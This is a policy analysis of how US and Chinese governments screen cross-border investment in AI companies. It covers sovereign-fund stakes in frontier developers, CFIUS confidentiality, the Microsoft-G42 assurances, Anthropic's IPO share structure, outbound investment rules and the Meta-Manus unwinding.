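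### What the figures hide about AI

The report sorts companies by standard industry codes and has no category for AI, so the table gives the 2025 filings for the codes that seem closest to AI developers and their suppliers.

| Industry of the US company | Notices | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishing | 20 | 4 |
| Computer systems design | 20 | 8 |
| Scientific research and development | 12 | 10 |
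| Data processing and web hosting | 6 | 2 |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 17 | 4 |

A frontier developer could appear in any of the first three rows, alongside companies that make accounting software or test new drugs, so the figures can't show how many AI developers CFIUS reviewed, or whether it reviewed any.

CFIUS also counted 166 filings that involved critical-technology companies. Japanese investors accounted for 20 of them, French investors for 16, Israeli investors for 15, and Chinese and Emirati investors for eight each. The count uses the same export-control definition of critical technology as the mandatory filing rule, so it may omit AI companies whose products needed no export licence in 2025. The analysis also excludes licensing, contracts and other arrangements that involve no acquisition, such as a computing deal that gives a foreign government access to a model.

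With a few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they have filed. The companies can disclose a review themselves, and the President must announce his decisions. If a foreign fund buys into a developer and nobody mentions CFIUS, outsiders can't tell whether the stake was too passive to review, the parties didn't file, or officials cleared the deal with or without conditions. The contents of mitigation agreements are also secret, so outsiders can't check from public records whether CFIUS has ever required a developer to keep its model weights away from an investor.

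MLex (2026) reported that Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, told a conference in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind" for the committee. He said that companies were putting AI into so many products that it was hard to consider as a separate technology. The committee considers how an AI system could be weaponised and, in biotechnology, whether companies are training models on personal data that could be misused. Pilkerton also saw potential risks in data centres. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS cases, thought the committee was looking most closely at AI agents.

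In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists who, according to Kirkland & Ellis, assess what a technology can do and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it. The firm expects CFIUS to keep paying attention to AI developers and to be wary of even small investments in data centres if they come with an observer's seat or information about the system's design.

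### Faster approval for allies and wider powers

The current policy is President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025), it promises a "fast-track" for investors from certain allied countries, provided they don't work with America's adversaries in the same fields. It also directs CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in strategic sectors, including technology.

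The Treasury began testing the fast track in May 2025 as the Known Investor Pilot Program. Investors who often file with CFIUS answer a long questionnaire in advance, so officials already know who they are when a deal arrives. The programme doesn't change which deals CFIUS can review or how the law requires it to review them. Covington calls the results mixed, saying that taking part is a lot of work and that the firm hasn't yet seen reviews become faster or more predictable.

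The 2025 figures don't show a general relaxation either. CFIUS cleared 66% of declarations, down from 78% in 2024. More investors may have used this short form of filing because they expected lenient treatment, and a government shutdown in the autumn strained the committee's staff. The evidence of leniency is better in cases led by the Justice Department, which often concern personal data. The department imposed conditions in 14% of its cases in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington says the department has become less insistent on conditions where the investor has no close tie to China or another country of concern.

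In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, the White House plans, "in consultation with Congress", to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technologies and to monitor certain greenfield investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new business instead of buying an existing one. Under the strategy, CFIUS would also consider whether a technology is available abroad and whether a deal would advance American innovation. The innovation test could benefit an investor who helps a developer build more data centres.

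The strategy doesn't specify which technologies the wider jurisdiction would cover. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, the strategy names AI and autonomy among 15 critical areas, but that list doesn't automatically change CFIUS's definition. If the new rules covered frontier models by name, a developer would count as a TID business whether or not the Commerce Department was restricting its exports. CFIUS could then review any investment that gave a foreign investor a board seat or technical information, and the dispute over the June letter would matter much less. Any requirement for small investors to file would still depend on export licences, unless the administration changed that test too.

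## Foreign state investors in AI developers

Funds owned by foreign governments hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. No government or company appears to have announced a US security review of any of these purchases, but one may have taken place, since CFIUS filings are confidential.

The table lists the best-documented holdings by the date of each publicly known purchase. "Unknown" means neither the company nor the fund appears to have published the figure or the right.

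| Developer | Investor | Purchases | Amount | Share | Votes, board or observer rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ATIC Third International, part of Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | March 2024 | About $500 million | About 3% then; unknown now | Non-voting shares; no board right reported |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Over $4.5 billion | About 1% after the November 2026 listing | Unknown |
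| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | September 2025, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | February and May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Temasek (Singapore) | February and May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | October 2024, October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia; the state fund owns about 17% of it) | May and December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
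| xAI | Qatar Investment Authority | December 2024, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | December 2024, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Humain, owned by the Saudi state fund | February 2026 | $3 billion | About 0.25% of SpaceX after the merger | Unknown |

Announcements of private funding rounds typically omit how much each investor paid and what rights it received. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $30 billion round in February, it named GIC as a joint leader, MGX as a co-leader, and the Qatari fund and Temasek as significant investors, but gave no individual amounts or rights. In May, it named GIC, MGX and Temasek again as investors in a $65 billion round, without saying how much each had paid. The Qatari fund was not on the May list, which could mean that it did not invest or that it invested too little to be named.

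The figures for GIC come from press reports. EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the fund's stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price. Anthropic was then worth about $1.5 trillion, so the estimate is consistent with the 1% stake given in Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). The percentage stakes for ATIC and Humain are estimates based on the prices they paid.

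Abu Dhabi's position is larger than any single row of the table suggests. Mubadala, the emirate's investment company, and G42, an Emirati AI company, both helped to found MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both MGX and G42. MGX holds shares in all three developers, which compete with one another. If it had the right to see unpublished technical information at each of them, it would know more about frontier AI development in the United States than any of the three does. Nothing public suggests that it has such rights, but this possibility is why access to information matters more here than the size of a stake.

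### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

The crypto exchange FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic before it collapsed in 2022, and by early 2024 it owned just under 8% of the company. FTX's bankruptcy managers had to sell the shares to repay customers. The sale went through a court, which gave outsiders an unusual view of who was allowed to buy.

In March 2024 CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic's executives had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's stake in the company on national security grounds. Anthropic's founders could object to a proposed investor but didn't plan to object to Mubadala, according to the same report. Court papers filed that month listed about two dozen buyers, who paid $884 million in total. ATIC Third International, a Mubadala company, paid about $500 million of that for about 16.7 million shares. FTX's managers sold the rest of the stake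 a few months later for about $450 million.

These shares carried no votes. If they carried no other rights either, CFIUS could not have reviewed a purchase by either Gulf state, so Anthropic was applying a stricter test than the government's. It's hard to say what that test was. A non-voting shareholder from any country has no obvious way to harm national security, and the Emirates had their own awkward ties to China at the time. Mubadala may have seemed safer because Washington already knew it as the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the US military. Alternatively, Anthropic may have cited national security when its concern was its reputation.

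Despite the reported refusal, Anthropic later took money from the Gulf. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would probably seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Qatari fund invested in Anthropic two months later. Saudi Arabia invested in another developer, xAI, through Humain.

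The FTX sale is good evidence that developers turn away some state investors before any official has to.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The money went from America to the Gulf, so CFIUS had no foreign investment to review, and the Treasury's outbound investment programme did not yet exist.

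The US government nevertheless obtained conditions. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to look into G42's links with Chinese companies. G42 sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and said it was removing Chinese equipment. The New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had helped bring about Microsoft's deal with G42 to keep China out.

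Microsoft and G42 then signed an agreement giving both governments assurances on matters such as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. The companies called it binding and the first of its kind, but did not publish the text. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its promises and enforce those penalties through arbitration in London. He also said that a later phase might involve sending advanced chips and even model weights to the Emirates, which would require the Commerce Department's approval.

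The arrangement between Microsoft and G42 resembles a CFIUS mitigation agreement in substance, with conditions on who sees the technology, who the customers are and which foreign suppliers are excluded. Officials had no power to block the purchase of shares, but they had leverage because they could refuse export licences for the chips. Without the chips, G42 had much less reason to want Microsoft as a partner.

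The G42 agreement's weak point is enforcement. If a party breaks a CFIUS agreement, the government can fine it or reopen the deal. Under the G42 agreement, as Smith described it, Microsoft had to act against any breach by G42, even though it had just invested $1.5 billion in the company and its president sat on the board. Some Republicans in Congress were unconvinced by the agreement, and in July 2024 two House committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the arrangement went further.

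Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated computing power in the Emirates equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. Microsoft presented the assurances as the reason officials granted the licences, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

### Chips for investment in 2025

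The Trump administration made a larger deal with the Emirates, this time for Emirati investment in the United States. In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced that the Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is about $140 billion a year, more than a quarter of the Emirates' annual output, so the figure is better treated as a goal than as a spending plan.

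In May Trump travelled to Abu Dhabi, where the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of the campus that G42 would build.

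The White House said the Emirates had promised in return to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones at home, and to bring their security rules closer to America's to keep the chips from being diverted. Officials appear to have taken the promise of matching investment seriously. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved the first Nvidia exports once the Emirates had made firm plans for equivalent investment. In November the department also authorised sales to G42 itself and to Humain.

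The Emirates offered this investment partly in exchange for an export licence, a use of investment unlike anything in the CFIUS rules. A licence is supposed to depend on whether the goods are safe to send. The exchange can be reconciled with that test, since data centres in America add to national strength and the Emirates did accept security conditions. But an official who is waiting for an investment has a reason to find those conditions good enough.

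David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the agreement by arguing that Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese equipment, and that racks of chips are easy to count and too large to smuggle out unnoticed. The second argument is a fair answer to the fear of stolen hardware, but it doesn't address remote use. A Chinese customer could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips, so the checks on customers matter a great deal.

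Trump's family also had a financial interest in a separate deal involving MGX. Two weeks before Trump's visit, a company partly owned by the family disclosed that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The New York Times examined the timing and found no evidence that either side had explicitly traded one deal for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Even so, anyone investigating whether foreign capital bought influence over American AI policy would find more to examine in this deal than in foreign shareholdings in the developers.

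### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish far more than one that raises money privately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock that matter for control:

- Class A, the ordinary shares sold to the public, has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights but generally no votes. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
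- A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, and elects a majority of the board.
- Class E, for employees other than the founders, votes only on certain limited matters.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) examines the final version, in which the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%. An earlier filing projected 14.7% and 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Both companies hold Class N stock, so neither has a general vote.

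If all of GIC's shares are Class A, its 1% stake would carry an estimated 0.7% of the general vote. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares make up 28% of the company and other partners hold some more, which leaves Class A with about 70%. GIC would therefore own roughly 1.4% of Class A, which as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote. Even if all Class A holders voted together, the founders could outvote them, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

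The founders' share also makes it much harder for a state-owned fund to reach 25% of the votes, the level at which it must notify CFIUS. An investor would now have to buy just over half of all Class A shares to get there. However, Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a foreign fund that bought a large block from Amazon would normally get votes that Amazon didn't have.

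The prospectus gives less information about smaller holders. US rules require a company to list anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and a fund with 1% falls well below that. Some of the missing information should come from the funds' own filings. Temasek and Mubadala, among others, already file quarterly lists of their US-listed shares, and the lists for the end of 2026 are due in February 2027. They will show how many shares each fund holds but not any side agreements.

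Any special rights would be in side agreements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that the 33 exhibits include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements typically let large private investors see financial information and have their shares registered for sale, and the information rights normally end when a company lists. The exhibits also include heavily redacted commercial contracts.

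Anthropic's IPO prospectus contains broad warnings about government action. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reported one of them on 3 October, before the public filing, and cautioned that companies routinely warn about policy changes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon among the dangers disclosed to investors, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) name the President in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. The warnings were hardly boilerplate, since a defence secretary and a commerce secretary had each restricted the company within the year.

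According to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026), Anthropic says that the US government is paying more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors. Anthropic warns that new rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China, require technical controls on access or limit where it deploys its models. Beijing could respond by restricting American models. These warnings concern foreign customers, but the same scrutiny could easily extend to shareholders who do business in both countries, as several Gulf funds do.

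### Whether a stake buys influence

A foreign state fund's investment in an AI developer can raise concerns even if the fund is never expected to take control. The fund might learn something useful, win favourable treatment for its country or make executives reluctant to offend its government. Those who are less worried usually reply that the stakes are small, that many carry no votes and that the founders would win any vote anyway. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that all three replies are correct about formal power. The position is similar at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has long held most of the votes and Humain's $3 billion investment became a tiny part of a company valued at $1.25 trillion.

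But the replies address voting, and the more plausible kinds of influence don't need votes. In his 2025 message, for example, Amodei wrote that an investor who might fund the next round has some soft power over a company that expects to need the money. He feared this would make later requests harder to resist. He proposed taking money with no conditions attached and refusing if the investors later asked for any.

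How well this soft power works depends on how badly the company needs any one fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing and still had $131 billion of it. GIC had contributed about 3% of the total. According to Zinner, the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it brought in about $117 billion more. Anthropic also has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power, so it may need outside money again. But a listed company can raise that money from thousands of investors, so losing one state fund would embarrass it more than threaten it. I expect this soft power to be strongest over a private developer that is short of cash.

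*'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026) reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, plans to stay invested in Anthropic after the listing. GIC describes the partnership as going beyond capital, with its global network supporting the company's expansion. It has also backed a venture that helps businesses adopt Claude. These ties could give Singapore early knowledge of commercial plans, or GIC's description could just be what large investors say about their portfolio companies.

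The export-control order of June 2026 is rough evidence that foreign shareholders in an American AI developer are at least as exposed to the US government as the developer is to them. Weeks after GIC, Temasek and MGX had joined the May round, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. No exemption for Singapore or the Emirates became public. The funds' investments did not protect them from US government action. If anything, their shares gave them a reason to want Anthropic to settle quickly on the government's terms, because a long shutdown would have cost them money.

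Contracts seem to provide more leverage than shares. Zinner argues this about Anthropic's suppliers, whose agreements set when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses rent, though he adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure it. A state that supplies land, electricity and data centres as well as capital would be in the same position. Abu Dhabi comes closest with OpenAI, since MGX owns shares in the developer and helps fund its American data centres, while G42 builds Stargate UAE. Humain agreed to build a large data centre for xAI in Saudi Arabia a few months before it bought shares in the company. A developer that has moved an important part of its computing power to a country has to consider how that government might respond if displeased.

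There appears to be no public case of a state fund changing how a developer trained a model or when it released one. This is only limited reassurance, because the most likely examples of influence would be decisions that nobody announces, such as keeping a product from discussing a ruler or not publishing a critical report. Still, the documented effects of Gulf money are on where data centres are built and who gets chips, and the US government took part in both kinds of decision.

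### Foreign-ownership checks on contractors

A developer that wants classified work faces a review of its owners that is separate from CFIUS. To get a facility clearance, a company must show that it is free of foreign ownership, control or influence, or accept measures that contain it. Under the federal rules for classified contracts, a company is subject to such influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the classified work.

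The company starts by filling in a standard form. It must say whether any foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its shares, whether foreigners sit on its board or can choose its members, what it owes to foreign lenders, and whether it earns at least 5% of its revenue from one foreign source or 30% from foreign sources combined. Officials will want to know more about any "yes", but it doesn't disqualify the company. A frontier developer that sells worldwide could easily have to answer "yes" on revenue even if it has no foreign shareholders.

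This form covers some investments outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. For example, a cleared developer would have to report a Gulf fund that held 5% of its non-voting shares, even if the fund had no special rights. The 5% threshold applies to each class of shares separately, so ATIC's 3% stake in Anthropic in 2024 could well have been more than 5% of the non-voting class that FTX was selling.

Officials require stronger safeguards when the investor has more power over the company. For a minority investor that can't choose a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If the investor can choose directors, officials may insist on security-cleared American outsiders on the board and a committee to supervise classified work. In the strictest arrangements, the foreign owner hands nearly all its voting rights to approved American citizens and keeps little more than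 the profits. The law also bars companies under a foreign government's control from contracts that involve the most sensitive secrets, unless officials grant a waiver.

Anthropic must have passed this examination to get its Top Secret facility clearance. Cleared companies must report significant changes in their foreign ties, so security officials may have reviewed Anthropic's later funding rounds even if CFIUS never did. Neither the examination nor any later reviews would be public.

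The checks protect classified information but don't cover a developer's ordinary products or unreleased research. The penalty is the loss of classified work, and a company with enough commercial revenue could choose the investor over that work. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to also examine foreign ownership for unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, but it generally exempted commercial products and services, which include much of the AI that agencies buy.

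ProPublica reported in March 2025 on court testimony that SpaceX, a cleared defence contractor, let Chinese investors buy its shares if they went through offshore vehicles in places such as the Cayman Islands. Officials might dislike such investment, but no law forbids a defence contractor to have Chinese shareholders as such, and the stakes may have been too small to matter on its foreign-ownership disclosure form. However, SpaceX now owns xAI's models, and a chain of offshore funds makes it harder for officials to identify the ultimate investors.

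## American investment in Chinese AI

Americans also invest in Chinese AI companies, and both governments screen those investments. The US government wants to keep American capital and expertise from helping China's military and security services. China's government wants to stop American companies from buying Chinese technology and hiring the people who made it. Both governments' screening has affected Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The US Treasury questioned an American venture firm's investment in Manus in 2025, and in 2026 China made Meta give up the company after buying it.

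### The American rule in force

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must report certain investments by a foreign subsidiary it controls, and must take all reasonable steps to stop the subsidiary from making forbidden ones. An American partner at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct the fund to make an investment that the rule would forbid an American firm to make.

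The rule covers purchases of shares, joint ventures, new businesses in China, and loans that give the lender a share of profits or the right to appoint directors. It mostly exempts publicly traded shares. The rule applies only if the other company is Chinese or has close financial ties to a Chinese company. For example, a holding company in a third country counts if it has a stake in a Chinese AI developer and gets more than half its revenue from that developer.

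American investors decide for themselves whether a deal is forbidden, notifiable or neither, and they file any required notice within 30 days after the deal closes. The Treasury may treat an investor who failed to make reasonable inquiries as if they had known the facts. No agency approves these deals in advance, as CFIUS can when foreigners invest in the United States.

How the rules treat an American investment in a Chinese AI company depends on what the company's system is for and how much computing power was used to train it. The table simplifies the categories in a chart by Pillsbury, a law firm.

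| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | Investment forbidden |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Investment forbidden |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Investment forbidden |
| Designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other uses | Notice required |
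| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice required |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice required |
| Any other | No duty |

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 40 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and an American who invests in its developer has to notify the Treasury. If the developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, new American investment in the developer becomes illegal. New investment would also be illegal with only the smaller model if its training data were mainly genetic sequences.

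The Treasury received about 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, roughly half the average of 106 potentially relevant deals a year that the US Treasury (2024) counted between 2021 and 2023 when it wrote the rule. The Treasury called that count a lower bound and tripled it for its cost estimates. The gap could mean that the rule drove investors away, that American interest in China was already falling, or that some investors didn't file. Investors who obey the law also file no notices for forbidden deals, because they don't make them.

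At least one investor has failed to file. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, describes a $200,000 fine in July 2026 for a company whose subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics firm without reporting it. A fine of more than twice the investment would matter to small investors but hardly to a large fund.

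### The 2025 law and the proposed rule

The programme was originally based on an executive order signed by President Biden in August 2023, which any later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, made the programme permanent on 18 December 2025 by adding it to the Defense Production Act. The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. It also extends the programme, which had applied only to China, to countries such as Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Congress left the technical details of this expansion to the Treasury (Covington, 2025).

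Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted in January that the first updates under the law would have no material impact, because other restrictions already limited investment in China's core defence sectors.

The Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 goes much further. It would forbid Americans to invest in a covered company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). (The proposal uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI".) It would remove the computing thresholds and the category of AI investments that require only a notice. In Rhodium Group's reading, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial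 robots, driverless cars and drones. The ban would apply equally to a company that makes a chatbot for hotels and to China's most advanced developer.

Other changes would make the rule harder to avoid:

- It would apply to a company anywhere if a Chinese citizen, company or government body can direct its management, through votes, a contract or some other means.
- A company's principal place of business could be wherever it does most of its work, whatever address it gives as its headquarters.
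- An American executive at a foreign company would have to notify the Treasury personally of notifiable deals that he or she knowingly directs.
- A deal that would otherwise need only a notice would become illegal if the Chinese company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies.

The proposed rules are not yet law. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the thresholds in the table still apply, and the new rules would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including purchases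 of stock.

Wiley describes the changes to the covered technologies and countries as modest, while Rhodium considers the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for this administration. The basic structure would survive, as Wiley says, but Rhodium's description fits AI better because a large group of investments would go from no duty to a complete ban.

Rhodium thinks the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for a single number to identify the advanced models. That is a good reason to distrust the thresholds, since developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing, and a capable agent may involve almost no training by the company that sells it. But a complete ban would also deprive the Treasury of information. Notices show which Americans are funding which Chinese developers, and a ban would leave no legal deals to report. Officials who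 mainly wanted to know about the investments could have required a notice for every AI deal instead, so the proposal seems aimed more at cutting off support than at gathering information.

It is less clear whether a ban would hold back Chinese developers. In 2024 the Treasury conceded that it could not tell to what extent investors from other countries would replace Americans. It argues that American investors also bring "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. That is believable for a venture firm that finds customers and recruits executives for a start-up, but a passive fund contributes little besides money, which other investors can supply.

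### Benchmark's investment in Manus

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. That spring, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in the company, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Semafor reported on 9 May that the US Treasury was examining the investment.

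The rule raised two questions about the deal: whether Butterfly Effect counted as Chinese, and whether it developed a covered type of AI system. Manus relied heavily on models that other companies had trained, so Butterfly Effect had probably not used 10²³ operations of its own. Manus is also a general-purpose assistant that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, so it isn't obviously a military, surveillance or hacking tool.

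In July 2025 the company moved to Singapore, after closing its Chinese offices and laying off staff. Rhodium says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. The move can't fully explain this difficulty, because the rule applies based on what an investor knows when it invests, and Benchmark invested while the company still had its Chinese offices. The nature of the product was probably at least as big an obstacle. The Treasury appears never to have announced a finding or a penalty.

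The proposed rule would remove both difficulties. Agent software would count as an AI system regardless of how little computing power its maker had used. An office in Singapore would not exempt a company if a Chinese citizen could still direct its management. Rhodium believes the wider test of where a company does business is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

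By the end of 2025 Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus |
| January 2026 | China opens a review |
| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
| June 2026 | Meta has cut Manus off from its data systems |
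| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users it is becoming independent again |
| Early September 2026 | The founders are back in control, but the ownership is unsettled |

American outbound investment rules were less of a problem for Meta than for Benchmark. The 2024 rule exempts a buyout of all the Chinese owners if the company no longer counts as Chinese under the rule. Washington objects to Americans strengthening a company that stays in Chinese hands, but an American takeover brings the technology to the United States. Beijing would rather keep the technology in China, so it had more reason to object to Meta's deal than to Benchmark's.

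The order blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus came from the office that runs security reviews of foreign investment at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. The commission's statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The legal basis was review measures that took effect in 2021. Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under those measures.

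It is not obvious how a Chinese law on foreign investment applies to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* mentions official concern about data transfers and about foreign ownership of services that operate in China. Quartz (2026) concludes that moving abroad does not protect a company whose technology and staff came from China. Since the commission gave no reasons, a founder can't tell which connection to China would be enough for the law to apply. It could be old offices, Chinese users, where engineers wrote the code, or the founders' citizenship. That uncertainty may suit Beijing, because it discourages more deals than a clear rule would.

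Undoing the purchase was difficult because Meta had already paid and had taken on Manus's staff. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had told employees to phase out Manus, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, about half of what Meta had paid. In August Manus said it would delete some users' data from the period after the acquisition, citing regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" that it did not name (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes discussions that could make Tencent, the Chinese technology company, the largest shareholder.

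It was not obvious that Meta had to obey, because its services are mostly unavailable in China and Manus had left the country. But Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising from Meta, and Beijing can more easily pressure people with family or business in China than a foreign corporation. Rallies' *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns* says that in March Beijing barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. Rallies is a stock-news aggregator and a weak source for such a serious claim. If the claim is true, it would help explain why the parties gave in.

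The Chinese order took effect faster than President Trump's order that Suirui sell Jupiter Systems. Meta and Manus were separating within four months of Beijing's decision, while the US government had to go to court to enforce Trump's order. Suirui could argue its case before a judge, but there is no sign that Meta or Manus tried to challenge the Chinese order in court.

### Chinese controls on developers

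The Manus decision was part of a wider tightening in 2026. Around the same time, Chinese agencies told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to reject American investment unless they had clearance first, and ByteDance faced similar limits, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz. These instructions probably matter more than the Manus order because they stop deals before anyone signs them and put the duty on the developer, whereas the American rule puts it on the investor.

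China also screens money and technology leaving the country. *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, a Law360 article by Freshfields lawyers, says that a new regulation on outbound investment introduces a broad national security review, with penalties that can apply to individuals. A Chinese founder who wanted to repeat Manus's move to Singapore would also have to consider that review.

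On 16 October 2026, less than a week before the Treasury published its proposal, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreign customers could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

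The Chinese draft is milder than Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order to Anthropic, which also restricted remote use. The exemptions suggest that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese AI. Chinese developers have won customers abroad largely by giving their models away, and strict controls would end that.

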